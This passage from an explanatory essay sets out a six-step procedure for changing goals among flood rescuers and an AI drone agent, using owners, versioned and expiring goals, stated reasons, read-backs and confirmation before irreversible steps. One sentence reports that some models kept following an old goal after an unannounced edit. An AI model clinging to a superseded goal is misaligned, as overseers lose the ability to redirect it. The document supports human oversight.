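Mirsky and colleagues note that, besides acting or asking, an agent can wait, interrupt someone, refuse or hand back control. Its choice should take account of any actions already under way. Stopping is not always safe. For example, a drone that hovers over a river while waiting for an answer uses up the battery it needs to get home. Any instruction to stop should therefore include a safe place to wait.

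### A procedure for the flood

The rescuers could combine these ideas into a six-step procedure and use it only for significant changes. Suppose "south bank first" is version 7 of the main goal, and the coordinator decides at 14:00 to replace it.

| Step | What the rescuers do | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name an owner | The coordinator alone may change the order of the banks, and a named deputy takes over at 18:00 | Only reasonable |
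| 2. Add a version and an expiry time | Version 8, "north bank first", starts at 14:10 and expires at 15:00 unless the coordinator renews it | Good evidence where software enforces it |
| 3. Give the reason | The north wall is leaking, and the houses behind it will flood first | Case studies |
| 4. List everyone affected | The boat commander, the drone agent, the fuel truck and the south-bank shelter | Only reasonable |
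| 5. Have each one restate it | Each replies with the version number and its next action | Some evidence, with known gaps |
| 6. Check before an irreversible step | The drone agent confirms the version and asks the coordinator before dropping the last raft | Some evidence from a similar test |

The collision at Überlingen shows the danger of having two sources of orders, but it doesn't show that naming one owner would prevent such accidents. A single owner can also become a bottleneck. The coordinator should own the priorities but leave the boats' routes to the commander, who can see the water. Facts don't need an owner, and anyone who finds a new leak should be able to report it.

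Version numbers and leases work when a program rejects outdated commands. Writing "expires at 15:00" in an agent's instructions is much weaker, because it works only if the model checks that time against a clock. The software that runs the agent should remove expired goals and insert the current one at every step, which also prevents a poor summary of the agent's context from losing or distorting the goal. It should also tell the agent when the goal changes, because some models have kept following the old goal after an unannounced edit. The drones need a default in case nobody renews version 8, such as staying above the people they have already found and calling the town hall.

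**Reason.** The scientific team's handovers suggest that work suffers when the reason is missing, although nobody in that study compared handovers with and without one. In the flood, the drone agent can tell from the reason what would make the order obsolete. If a drone sees engineers finish repairing the wall at 14:40, the agent can report this without waiting for the order to expire.

The argument for telling everyone affected by a change is that partial news can do more harm than none. That argument rests on invented payoffs and doesn't show whether people will remember everyone. The coordinator could ask each person and agent on the list who else depends on them. For example, it would be easy to forget the south-bank shelter, whose staff are expecting boats that will no longer come.

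Discussing "what if" questions seemed to help soldiers understand their leader's intent. But an agent can repeat "north bank first" without fully acting on it, so the drone agent should also report what it will stop doing, such as "I'll leave two drones above occupied roofs and bring the other ten across at 14:10". The coordinator can then compare this report with the map.

**Final check.** Human review helped in the test with three simulated drones, but the operators approved plans before the drones set out, so the result supports checking in general more than checking at the last moment. The software should confirm the version in the same step that releases the raft, so that the check can't go out of date as it did at Amazon. A drone that has lost contact can't do this, so it should take only actions it can undo, such as marking the person's position and staying in sight, unless the coordinator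 has already told it what to do when someone will drown before contact returns.
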